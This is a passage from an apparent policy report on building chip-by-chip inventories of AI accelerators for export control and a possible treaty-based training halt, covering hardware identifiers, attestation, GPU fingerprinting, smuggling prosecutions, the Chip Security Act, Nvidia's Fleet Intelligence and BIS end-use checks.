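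An inspector can read a label on a server without power. In the hypothetical count a year after the sale, 1,200 of Example Cloud's H100s were in boxes or with a forwarding agent. Labels may be the only identifiers available for those chips unless someone unpacks the servers and plugs them in.

The board also stores a serial number, which Nvidia's management library returns when the chip is running. It should match the printed one, so a mismatch warrants a closer look. But both numbers identify the board, so two chips on one board may share them. If a 72-chip rack had 36 such boards, an inspector who counted serial numbers would record only 36 chips.

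A repair shop may also be able to take a working chip off a damaged board and mount it on another. If a destruction certificate under the treaty draft gives only a board's serial number, it proves that the owner destroyed the board, but the chip may still be running.

Chips are replaced often enough that any register of them would need frequent changes. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), a conference talk by two Nvidia employees, describes a 0.01% failure rate as "a daily guarantee" in fleets of more than 10,000 chips. If 0.01% of Example Cloud's 8,000 chips failed each day, about 72 failures would occur between two 90-day updates of the treaty draft's register. Many failures probably need only a restart. But each replacement removes one identifier from the list and adds another, and an inspector without repair records couldn't tell whether the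 chip had been replaced after a failure or swapped for another reason.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants arranged for large quantities to be sent on to China in unmarked boxes.

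According to the indictment, when the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the real machines. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker removing and attaching labels and serial number stickers on the dummies and their boxes.

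The Justice Department stresses that these are allegations, and its summary doesn't specify whether the stickers came from genuine servers. Either way, an inspector who found the right serial number on a box would have learned nothing about the machine inside.

At the H100's release price, the chips for one eight-chip server cost about $272,000, so the alleged $2.5 billion would buy around 9,000 such servers. Thousands of dummies could therefore stand in for a substantial part of the purchase.

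Dummies like these fool only inspectors who count machines and read labels. A server without working electronics can't start, so switching on a few machines chosen at random would probably expose the scheme. Storing the servers in a warehouse makes that check more awkward, because nobody expects stored servers to be running.

### Identifiers that software reports

A running Nvidia chip reports a UUID, a long string of characters meant to be unique to that chip. Two chips on one board can share a serial number, but they have different UUIDs. An operator can collect thousands of UUIDs in minutes.

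However, the inspector receives the UUIDs through the operator's own software, so a dishonest operator could alter them on the way. UUIDs are also not secret, so anyone who has seen one can copy it.

Software sometimes duplicates identifiers by accident. Shodan's *CVE-2026-24218*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes how the factory setup of Nvidia's DGX systems copied one software image onto several machines and gave them identical SSH host keys. These keys identify a server to people who log in over a network. They don't identify individual chips, but an inspector who counted servers by their keys would have counted several of these machines as one.

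A server that is switched off may still provide some information through its management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. NVIDIA notes that some of the controller's functions work without powering on the main machine. The controller still needs electricity, and whether it can list the chips while the main machine is off depends on the server.

#### Twelve thousand chips on the open internet

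The Israeli security firm Lava showed in 2026 how easily outsiders can collect these identifiers. Many operators monitor their chips with Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, and Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read the tool's output without a password. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), four scans between March and May found more than 12,000 unique GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations. The output included each chip's exact model, UUID, power consumption and utilization.

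With UUIDs, researchers can count a chip once even if it appears in several scans, which they couldn't do with totals alone. Locating the chips is harder. According to Lava's figures, 5,274 of them are in the United States, 2,054 in Romania and 1,967 in China. Researchers scanning over the internet can infer a server's country from its network address, but an operator can route traffic through another country.

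In October 2026, Lava also reported 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. US rules bar exports of these chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* notes that Lava couldn't establish where the chips physically were. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, the 32 chips equal 80 H100s, enough to reach the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

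The UUIDs of the 32 chips could still help investigators. If Nvidia's records connect each UUID to a sale, the company could look up each chip's first buyer, and investigators would know whom to question. Investigators would first have to confirm that the chips exist, because the monitoring pages are unsigned plain text and an operator could publish invented UUIDs.

A network address can also point to the wrong company. The cloud provider Voltage Park confirmed to Lava that its customers had set up all the exposed DCGM Exporters on its systems. Someone who looked up an exporter's address would find Voltage Park and might never learn the customer's name.

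Help Net Security reports that Lava found 12,096 servers with exposed monitoring pages that described their network adapters. Some of these servers also exposed DCGM Exporter, which let the researchers link the chips' activity to the server and network around them. One server had an active 400-gigabit-per-second port, but the speed doesn't show what the port was connected to.

Leaks like this can help investigators but are a poor basis for a census. Lava's 12,000 GPUs equal less than a tenth of a percent of the world's AI chips, and they include gaming cards. Lava has advised operators to take the pages off the public internet, so repeating the scans may well find fewer.

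### Attestation, step by step

Attestation replaces a number that anyone can copy with a secret that should never leave the chip. The maker gives each chip its own secret key during manufacture and issues a certificate containing the matching public key. A check then goes roughly as follows:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a challenge that includes a new random number.
2. The chip combines this number with measurements of its own firmware, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back.
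3. The inspector's computer uses the public key in the chip's certificate to check the signature. It then checks who signed the certificate, and follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate from the maker that it already trusts.
4. It compares the firmware measurements with the maker's reference values and checks that the maker hasn't revoked the certificate.

The random number prevents an operator from passing off a recorded reply as a new one. A 256-bit number has about 10^77 possible values, so the same one won't come up twice by chance. For the last step, NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service and supplies files of reference values. It also includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers.

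In the first example, Example Cloud's two sites held 7,520 chips, but the counts added up to 8,000 because 480 chips were counted at both. If the inspector had used attestation at each visit, they would have found only 7,520 different keys. Moving racks between visits, or forwarding messages from one site to the other, wouldn't have added any keys.

If the new owner of the 480 missing chips cooperated, Example Cloud could still return valid replies from all 8,000 keys by forwarding challenges to those chips over the internet. An inspector would have to visit or measure signal timing to notice that the chips were elsewhere. Attestation gives no result for a chip that is switched off, so a missing reply may mean a missing chip or an unplugged server.

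#### Copied keys

The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia didn't design the security system behind its attestation to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. An attacker with specialized laboratory equipment might be able to extract a key and let another device answer in the chip's place.

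Extracting keys would probably be too slow for an ordinary smuggler. Every chip has its own key, so faking the 480 missing H100s would mean extracting 480 keys, unless the attacker found a flaw that all the chips shared. A government that wanted to hide chips during a halt would have more money and time.

#### Trusting the maker

The inspector also has to trust the maker, because whoever controls the root certificate can decide which devices count as genuine. This is a serious problem for an international halt. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor, which Nvidia denies.

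Checking a signature requires only public certificates, so inspectors from any country could carry copies and check signatures without contacting Nvidia's servers. They would still depend on Nvidia for up-to-date lists of revoked certificates and for the sales records that show where a chip should be.

#### Which chips support it

Nvidia's guide to secure AI computing, which Tee and Happel cite, covers the Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Blackwell has expanded attestation features. Nvidia planned to introduce its location software on Blackwell first and was still looking for ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

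A year later, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, described a certificate built into every Nvidia data center GPU at manufacture. That claim is probably too broad if it is meant to include Ampere chips such as the A100, so inspectors shouldn't count on attestation for an A100 until they have tried it. Microsoft's earlier licenses for the United Arab Emirates covered a mix of chips that included A100s, for which inspectors might have to rely on labels and UUIDs.

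Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited by Reuters. Google puts a security chip, Titan, in servers to establish their identity, and Amazon's Nitro hardware can attest to what software runs on its cloud servers. Titan and Nitro identify a machine or its software, but they may not give an outsider separate proof for each AI chip.

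Both companies would also be vouching for their own chips, which is a problem for an outside inspector. Google, for example, designs the TPUs in its data centers, issues any certificates for them and keeps the records. When a cloud provider buys Nvidia chips, by contrast, a company other than the owner, Nvidia, can confirm which chips were sold. To check Google's TPUs, the inspector would need evidence from elsewhere, such as production figures from the factory that makes them.

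AMD sells its chips to outside buyers, as Nvidia does, and markets its MI350 series with features for verifying the hardware's integrity. For a census, AMD would also have to connect its certificates to sales and let inspectors check them.

### Telling chips apart by their physical differences

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a program can fingerprint a chip by measuring some of the differences. This requires no stored key that someone could extract. An inspector could also take the fingerprint without the maker's permission, which might make the method acceptable to governments that don't trust an American company's certificates.

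Tee and Happel tested a fingerprint on 24 Nvidia H200s that they rented through a cloud marketplace. In their program, processing units all over the chip repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on small differences in the hardware, and the list of results is the fingerprint. The inspector supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the timing of the races, so a stored answer to one seed is useless for another.

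The program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs served as registered fingerprints, and the other two served as tests. The most similar registered fingerprint with the same seed came from the right chip for 98.8% of test runs (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. Using two test runs per chip and keeping the better match produced no errors, but the confidence interval still extends down to 98.5%.

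An error rate of 1.5% is high for a halt, since it would mean 120 wrong identifications among 8,000 chips. Identification also gets harder with more chips, because the number of pairs that the program could confuse grows from 276 for 24 chips to about 32 million for 8,000. Tee and Happel expect larger collections to require more runs per chip.

An inspector could avoid much of this difficulty by checking a claim instead of searching the whole list. To test whether a chip is number 04321, the program has to compare it with only one registered entry. But the reported accuracy doesn't show how well this would work, because the experiment always selected the closest registered chip and so would have matched even an unregistered substitute. Inspectors would need a cut-off for rejecting poor matches, and to know how often it rejects genuine chips and accepts substitutes. The data are encouraging,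 because runs on the same chip were generally much more alike than runs on different chips, though occasionally two runs on the same chip differed a lot.

#### How long a fingerprint lasts

Nobody has yet shown that the H200 fingerprints survive years of use. Tee and Happel list transport, restarts and temperature changes among the conditions that still need testing. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) compared several fingerprinting methods on small, cheap computers, and one worked only until the device rebooted.

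Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of an L40's 142 processing units takes to fetch data from the shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units was different, and a classifier told the two cards apart every time. An hour at full load didn't change the pattern. These results are encouraging, but two cards can't show how often two chips among thousands would look alike, and an hour's test can't show whether the pattern would stay the same through a halt, which might last for decades.

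#### Registering chips that are already in use

Tee and Happel propose that makers register fingerprints before selling the chips. It is too late to do that for the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, but inspectors could register those on a first visit. Inspectors should use each seed only once, so ten years of checks every three months would require 40 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would take about 15 minutes, and all the chips at a site could run the program at the same time. Registering a chip this way wouldn't connect it to its original sale, but it would let inspectors check later whether the same chip was still there.

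Security also needs more work. An evader might learn to predict a chip's answers or to run the program faster than inspectors expect. The time saved could hide the delay caused by moving the chip farther away, which is easier in a 2.9-second test than in one that takes milliseconds. Tee and Happel recommend developing several different fingerprints, so that defeating one wouldn't be enough.

#### Fingerprints in finished models

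Researchers have also used "fingerprinting" to mean identifying a chip's family from a finished model. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the research group UnemploymentLabs had found telltale statistical patterns in the published weights of several Chinese models. Developers start training from random numbers, which the software generates differently depending on the chip's number of processing units. Hopper chips have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

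The group could infer the chip family and roughly how many chips a developer had used, but not which individual chips or where they were. During a halt, this might provide evidence that someone had trained a new model on a particular generation of hardware. It would work only if the model's weights became public, and it couldn't help an inspector check a serial number.

### How much tampering should an identifier withstand?

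How well a chip's identifier holds depends on who might cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers companies, well-funded private groups and states separately, and argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, because inspectors only need to be able to tell that someone has broken a device. Ansari compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments.

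Chip identifiers can meet this standard better together than separately. A label moved to another server will no longer match the serial numbers stored inside. If someone copies a key to another device, that device should fail the fingerprint test, if fingerprints prove reliable. Just one of these checks would have exposed the dummies in the $2.5 billion case, because they couldn't have returned any electronic identifier.

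A mismatch shows that something has changed, but inspectors still have to find out why. At a site with 8,000 chips, routine repairs could cause dozens of mismatches between one update of the register and the next. An owner could hide a few dishonest swaps among them unless each repair record listed the identifiers of both the old part and the new one.

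## How could license records be turned into a chip-by-chip inventory?

An authority could build a chip-by-chip inventory by joining license files to records that companies already keep. License files identify the buyers, shipping papers show what was sent to them, manufacturers have the serial numbers, and data center operators know where the chips are. An ordinary laptop could compare the lists, since a list of all 20 million AI chips would take up 2 gigabytes at 100 characters per chip. Obtaining the lists is harder, because many companies in several countries hold them.

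### From a buyer's name to a rack

The authority first needs to know which buyers to ask for serial numbers. For licensed sales, BIS's files name the buyers, and a congressional committee released some of these records in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent's figure is twice the per-company limit that the press reported in May. None of the chips had shipped by May 11, so Tencent would have had no serial numbers to hand over.

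Exporters' shipping papers show which approved goods were shipped, when, and to what address. A packing list usually describes servers or racks, and it may well give a serial number for a rack but none for the 72 chips inside.

To identify individual chips, the authority has to get records from the manufacturers. A chip maker can list the chips it sold, but its customer is often a company that builds servers. That company should have a record of which chips it put in each server, if only to handle warranty claims. The authority can match the two sets of records by chip identifier, then match the server maker's records to the packing list by server serial number. If the server maker kept poor records, the authority loses track of every chip in a server.

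The operator then supplies an asset list with the identifier, server, rack and site of every chip, and the date when someone last read the identifier. Employees have to scan labels for chips in boxes. The authority should also ask for records of repairs, sales and disposals, because these explain many of the differences it will find.

Finally, the authority compares the identifiers of the shipped chips with those on the asset list. Some chips will be on both lists, some only on the first and some only on the second.

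| Record | Who holds it today | How a US authority could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses and export filings | The US government | It already has them |
| Shipping papers | Exporters, for five years | Request or subpoena |
| Chip serial numbers and first buyers | Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers | Request or subpoena, for US companies |
| Chips installed in each server | Server manufacturers, many of them outside the United States | Subpoena for US companies; elsewhere, a contract or help from the local government |
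| Asset list with rack positions | Data center operators | License condition, or help from the local government |
| Repairs, sales and disposals | Operators, manufacturers and repair companies | As for the company that holds them |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on export controls, already lets the Commerce Department demand records and issue subpoenas. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records during the Megaspeed investigation, so it could probably obtain the chip makers' lists.

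Asset lists are harder to get from operators abroad. BIS could make a list a condition of any new license, but it can't change the conditions of sales that have already closed. For those sales, it could threaten to refuse the operator more chips, which would work only if the operator wants more. Under a treaty, each government would collect the lists from operators in its own territory.

License files are convenient, but they leave out chips in the United States and every sale that needed no license. For a halt, it would be better to start with the chip makers' complete sales lists and use license files to check the foreign sales. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

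### A comparison with 18,400 chips

Suppose a company called Sample Compute bought H100s under several licenses. The manufacturers' lists and shipping papers together identify 18,400 chips that went to it. The company's asset list has 17,900 entries, and 17,650 identifiers appear in both sets of records.

| Group | H100s |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the company | 18,400 |
| Listed by the company | 17,900 |
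| On both lists | 17,650 |
| Shipped but not listed | 750 |
| Listed but not in the shipping records | 250 |

Although 750 shipped chips are missing, the totals differ by only 500 because the company's list includes 250 unexplained chips, which offset a third of the loss. If the company had listed another 500 chips from unknown sources, the totals would have matched with 750 chips still missing.

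The error affects how urgent the case looks, because at the speed assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, 500 H100s would take 58 days to reach the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and 750 would take 39.

Most of the differences may have ordinary explanations. Here is how the numbers might fall as the authority works through the company's other records:

| Explanation | Chips it accounts for | Still missing | Still unexplained |
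|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 750 | 250 |
| The manufacturer replaced broken chips | 180 old, 180 new | 570 | 70 |
| A clerk mistyped identifiers | 20 on each list | 550 | 50 |
| A forwarding agent still holds chips in boxes | 310 | 240 | 50 |
| The company bought used chips | 40 | 240 | 10 |

Each warranty replacement or typing error creates two mismatches, one on each list. Someone should still look at the 180 broken chips and the 310 in boxes, but the authority knows where they are.

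That leaves 240 missing chips, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and 10 that the company can't account for. The authority can look up those 10 in the shipping records for every other buyer. If a manufacturer shipped them to a company in another country, the authority has found an unreported resale. If no manufacturer has a record of them, the entries may be invented.

A dishonest operator could defeat the comparison. Sample Compute may have received the serial numbers with the goods, so it could have sold the 240 chips and left their numbers on its asset list. The records would still match, and only a check of the hardware would reveal the sale.

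### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a bill, the *Chip Security Act*, that would give Commerce explicit power to keep a list of exported chips. The original version, from May 2025, came from Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan. Before they could be exported, advanced chips would have needed a way to verify their location. License holders would have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Commerce could also have chosen to "maintain a record" of each product's location and current end-user, and to require license holders to supply the data.

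The clause seems to mean each physical unit, since a product model has no single location. But the bill covers computers as well as chips, so Commerce could perhaps make one entry for a server with eight chips. The clause doesn't mention serial numbers, racks or networks, and it sets no schedule for updates. Because it uses the word "may", Commerce could also decide not to keep a record.

Later versions gave companies more ways to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted periodic audits, certifications by American companies, or signals that show roughly how far a chip is from a trusted server. It also extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year, but kept the record clause.

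The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That version offers a similar choice of methods. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits are only "periodic". Operators who know when an inspector is coming can move hardware beforehand. The criticism is sound, and the earlier example of racks trucked between North and South shows how operators could do this.

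Rehman also points out that the committee kept the record clause but left it optional, and argues that Commerce should have to keep the record because it could later help verify a treaty. This requirement matters more because the act allows a choice of methods. An American company that runs a data center abroad could comply by certifying that all its chips are accounted for, without giving BIS a list that anyone else could check. Commerce could therefore carry out the entire act without receiving any serial numbers.

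#### Who would have to supply the data

In June 2026, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment to a larger package. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let Commerce demand data from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security. That would cover nearly every company in this section's first table. The original clause covered only companies with a license or another authorization to export, and a server manufacturer may have neither.

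The new wording may be narrower in one respect, because it concerns products "being exported", while the original could require data from anyone who had already received a license. The original might have been more useful for chips exported years ago, although a court could read either text differently.

Three other parts of the June text limit its value for a halt:

- It doesn't apply to chips in the United States.
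- It excludes the chips inside network switches, which could have helped inspectors work out how large a cluster is.
- It drops a study of "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip computes, that the 2025 bill had required.

#### The defense bill of December 2026

Huizenga had already drafted an amendment in 2025 to attach the act to another bill. The 2026 attempt got much further. On December 4, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve. Her sources said the act had undergone "minimal changes".

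Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, so whether it included the record clause was still unknown. Eastland describes an act that will require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This fits the earlier versions but doesn't show whether Commerce may keep its own record. "Minimal changes" suggests that the clause survived, but the clause is short, and negotiators could have removed it without changing the rest of the act.

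Even if the clause becomes law, it won't produce an inventory quickly. The June text gave Commerce a year to issue its final rule, while the treaty draft allows 120 days for a first register of all large clusters.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Nvidia has a tool that could produce many of the operators' lists without a new law. On November 30, 2026, the company announced an expansion of its export control compliance programs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the expansion will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. These providers, often called neoclouds, specialize in AI computing. They will use the service to verify which chips they have and where the chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department.

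Nvidia says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips the company had shipped by late 2025.

The provider installs an open-source program on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that the program reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper and newer chips but includes attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, it therefore has to rely on identifiers that are easier to fake.

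*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) reports that operators can view their chips by site and by individual server, and see how well the links between servers perform. This information would fill several fields of a halt census, including some evidence of which chips work together.

BIS would probably see much less. The published accounts describe a tool that helps a provider prove its inventory during an audit, and none mentions a live connection for BIS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in early November that even Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. By then, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require enrollment from companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips.

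Jacobs had doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement partly addresses this by giving neoclouds that want more chips a reason to enroll, though it gives none to companies that buy their servers second-hand. Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts or how auditors will confirm a location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for providers that refuse.

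Nvidia's chief executive doesn't present the tool as sufficient either. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his December 3 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

### Why keep a registry before a halt?

With a permanent registry, an authority would not have to collect all these lists in the first weeks of a halt, when some of their owners would have good reason to get rid of them. Exporters may discard their records after five years, and server manufacturers can go out of business. If the authority recorded each sale as it happened, it would have to trace only the most recent changes.

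A chip-by-chip inventory would also help export enforcement. Prosecutors and reporters usually describe smuggling cases in dollars or in loosely defined units. A letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee refers to cases involving $510 million in diverted servers and $160 million in actual and attempted exports of H100s and H200s. At the H100's release price, $510 million would buy about 15,000 chips, enough for about 1,900 eight-chip servers. But this is only a guess, because server prices include other parts and change over time.

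A count can also go wrong when a source calls servers "chips". *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, mentions a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, close to the price of eight H100s, so the 600 "chips" were probably servers containing around 4,800 chips in total. If they were H100s, 4,800 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in six days, while 600 would take seven weeks. With a registry, investigators could look up the identifiers and find out whether the 600 were chips or servers.

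### What it would cost and whether it can work

The committee's bill is expected to cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. A year's pay for all ten would buy about 70 H100s. Companies without a license would have to supply information on request, and the office expects them to have it readily available.

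The estimate leaves out much of what companies would spend. By law, the office doesn't count a new condition for an export license as a mandate, so its figure for private costs excludes what exporters would pay to audit or track their licensed chips. The office also didn't estimate the cost of a halt census. The 10 employees would write rules, process applications and prepare reports.

Investigating mismatches could be the authority's largest expense. Sample Compute's lists had 1,000 mismatches for 18,400 shipped chips, or about 5.4%. At that rate, a million chips would produce 54,000 mismatches, and resolving them at an hour each would occupy 30 people for a year. Software could pair most of the warranty replacements automatically, so the real workload might be much lower, but 10 employees could not do this work on top of their other duties. Even a staff of several hundred would be cheap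 for a government that believed unregulated training could end in catastrophe.

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since weakened that argument by requiring some of its own customers to track chips. An inventory is also easier than continuous tracking, because companies that own expensive hardware normally keep lists of it for insurance, repairs and taxes.

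The objection is stronger for small owners and for chips in storage. A university with three servers may have a poor asset list, and Fleet Intelligence can't read a chip that is switched off. For these cases, the authority would need label scans and a simple form, and should expect more errors.

### Security and foreign governments

Nvidia has campaigned against proposals to build remote controls into chips, arguing in August 2025 that a kill switch or secret backdoor would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This is a reasonable concern about chips that can be disabled remotely, but a registry doesn't require that ability. According to the June text, nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence can't turn a chip off.

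The registry itself is a more serious security risk. A file with the location of every large cluster would be valuable to spies and thieves, and an enemy could use it as a target list in a war. Competitors could learn a company's plans from its purchases. An authority can reduce the risk by keeping rack positions at the site and storing only the identifiers and totals centrally.

Two parties could also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find the identifiers their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The manufacturer and the operator in the example would learn which 17,650 identifiers match, and only the mismatches would need investigation. Scrambling each serial number with a public formula wouldn't keep it secret, because serial numbers follow a pattern. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and a computer can try all of them in seconds.

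Foreign governments may object to the registry because the United States would hold a list of chips in their countries, partly based on data that operators send to an American company. The June text tells Commerce to propose ways to apply its rules in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, so Huizenga evidently expected this problem. Governments could solve it by keeping national registers under common rules and giving inspectors access. The treaty draft would have them report to an international body, which would make the registers easier to compare.

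The exemption for American sites is harder to defend to other countries. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a register of exported chips would leave out most of what a foreign government would want to verify. This may be acceptable for export controls, which are meant to track chips abroad. But under a halt, other countries would be very unlikely to open their data centers to inspectors if the United States declared none of its own chips. The US government would need a separate law or treaty obligation to register those chips.

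### Chips already in use

A registry that starts with new sales misses the millions of AI chips already in use, including old H100s that can still complete a banned training run.

The matching procedure can also be applied retroactively. Many of the records for the H100 generation should still exist, and the authority could collect them before the five-year limit runs out. Where the records are gone, inspectors can register the chips they find under their current owner. They would then have no evidence of how many chips the owner originally received, so they would not notice if a chip had left before their first visit.

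The authority can limit this gap by comparing the number of each chip model produced worldwide with the number owners declare. But without the old sales records, it wouldn't know which country to search first for the unaccounted-for chips.

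## How can each kind of record be checked against the chips themselves?

Two lists can match and still be wrong about the hardware, so an inspector has to see the chips or query them electronically. An inspector who has only a license can count the chips and compare the total with the licensed quantity. A list of identifiers also lets the inspector ask to see particular chips, and checking a few hundred may be enough to reveal that many of 100,000 are missing.

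### What happens in an end-use check

BIS already sends officials abroad to check on buyers and exported goods. They do pre-license checks before a sale to establish whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications to confirm whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as intended.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS checks exports on site, based on checks related to Russia and Belarus. A specialist searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky transactions, including some that needed no license. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. An officer goes to the goods' final destination and collects evidence. The officer then recommends a rating of "favorable" if the company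 is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access.

Of the 676 checks in the audit, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Nearly one in seven therefore ended without an answer.

The advance notice is a problem for anyone counting AI chips. A company that has sold some of its servers could borrow others before the officer arrives, or set up dummies, as prosecutors allege happened in the $2.5 billion server case. But BIS can't easily stop giving notice, since US officials usually need the local government's consent to inspect a company on its territory.

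### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so AI chips account for only some of them.

Export control officers, the enforcement staff BIS posts to embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the visits. There were 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A 2025 House bill, in an unofficial copy on congress.wiki, gives the number as 11 and notes that dozens of countries had no assigned officer. Twelve officers would each have made about 135 checks a year, or more than one every two working days.

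Other officials make the remaining visits. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that BIS gave no guidance to staff from another Commerce agency who carry out some of the checks. GAO warned that this could make monitoring inconsistent across countries.

The staff has grown since then. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The 40 new officers would monitor end use and work to stop illegal transfers abroad, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (*BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). At the 2025 pace per officer, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year.

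They would also have more licensed sales to check. Besides the five countries with monthly reports, the November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, unless only preapproved entities take part in the sale, as Holland & Knight explains.

A halt would require far more visits. The low end of the earlier estimate for data centers above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 sites. Visiting each one every three months would mean 40,000 visits a year, or work for about 300 officers at the 2025 pace. The number of officers needed would be higher, because inspecting a large site could take a team several days. Governments could afford the officers but would have to hire and train them, and the treaty draft allows only 120 days for the first register.

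#### Checks that nobody finished

BIS has had trouble keeping up with even its current number of checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined all 642 post-shipment verifications on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports for a check, or roughly one in 10,000.

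The auditors' findings about follow-up are more worrying than this rate, since most exports are ordinary goods and BIS concentrates on the risky ones. Specialists had left 99 of the 642 checks open past their deadlines. Officers had never made the visits for 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to put Chinese companies with bad or inconclusive results on a watch list.

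BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit. Their case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to open each case to see whether it was late. The goods due for inspection in the 23 missed visits were worth $1.75 million, about the price of 51 H100s, so no large chip shipment was among them. But BIS lost track of 99 cases out of a few hundred, so it would need much better software before it could follow millions of chips.

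### What an inspector can conclude from a licensed quantity

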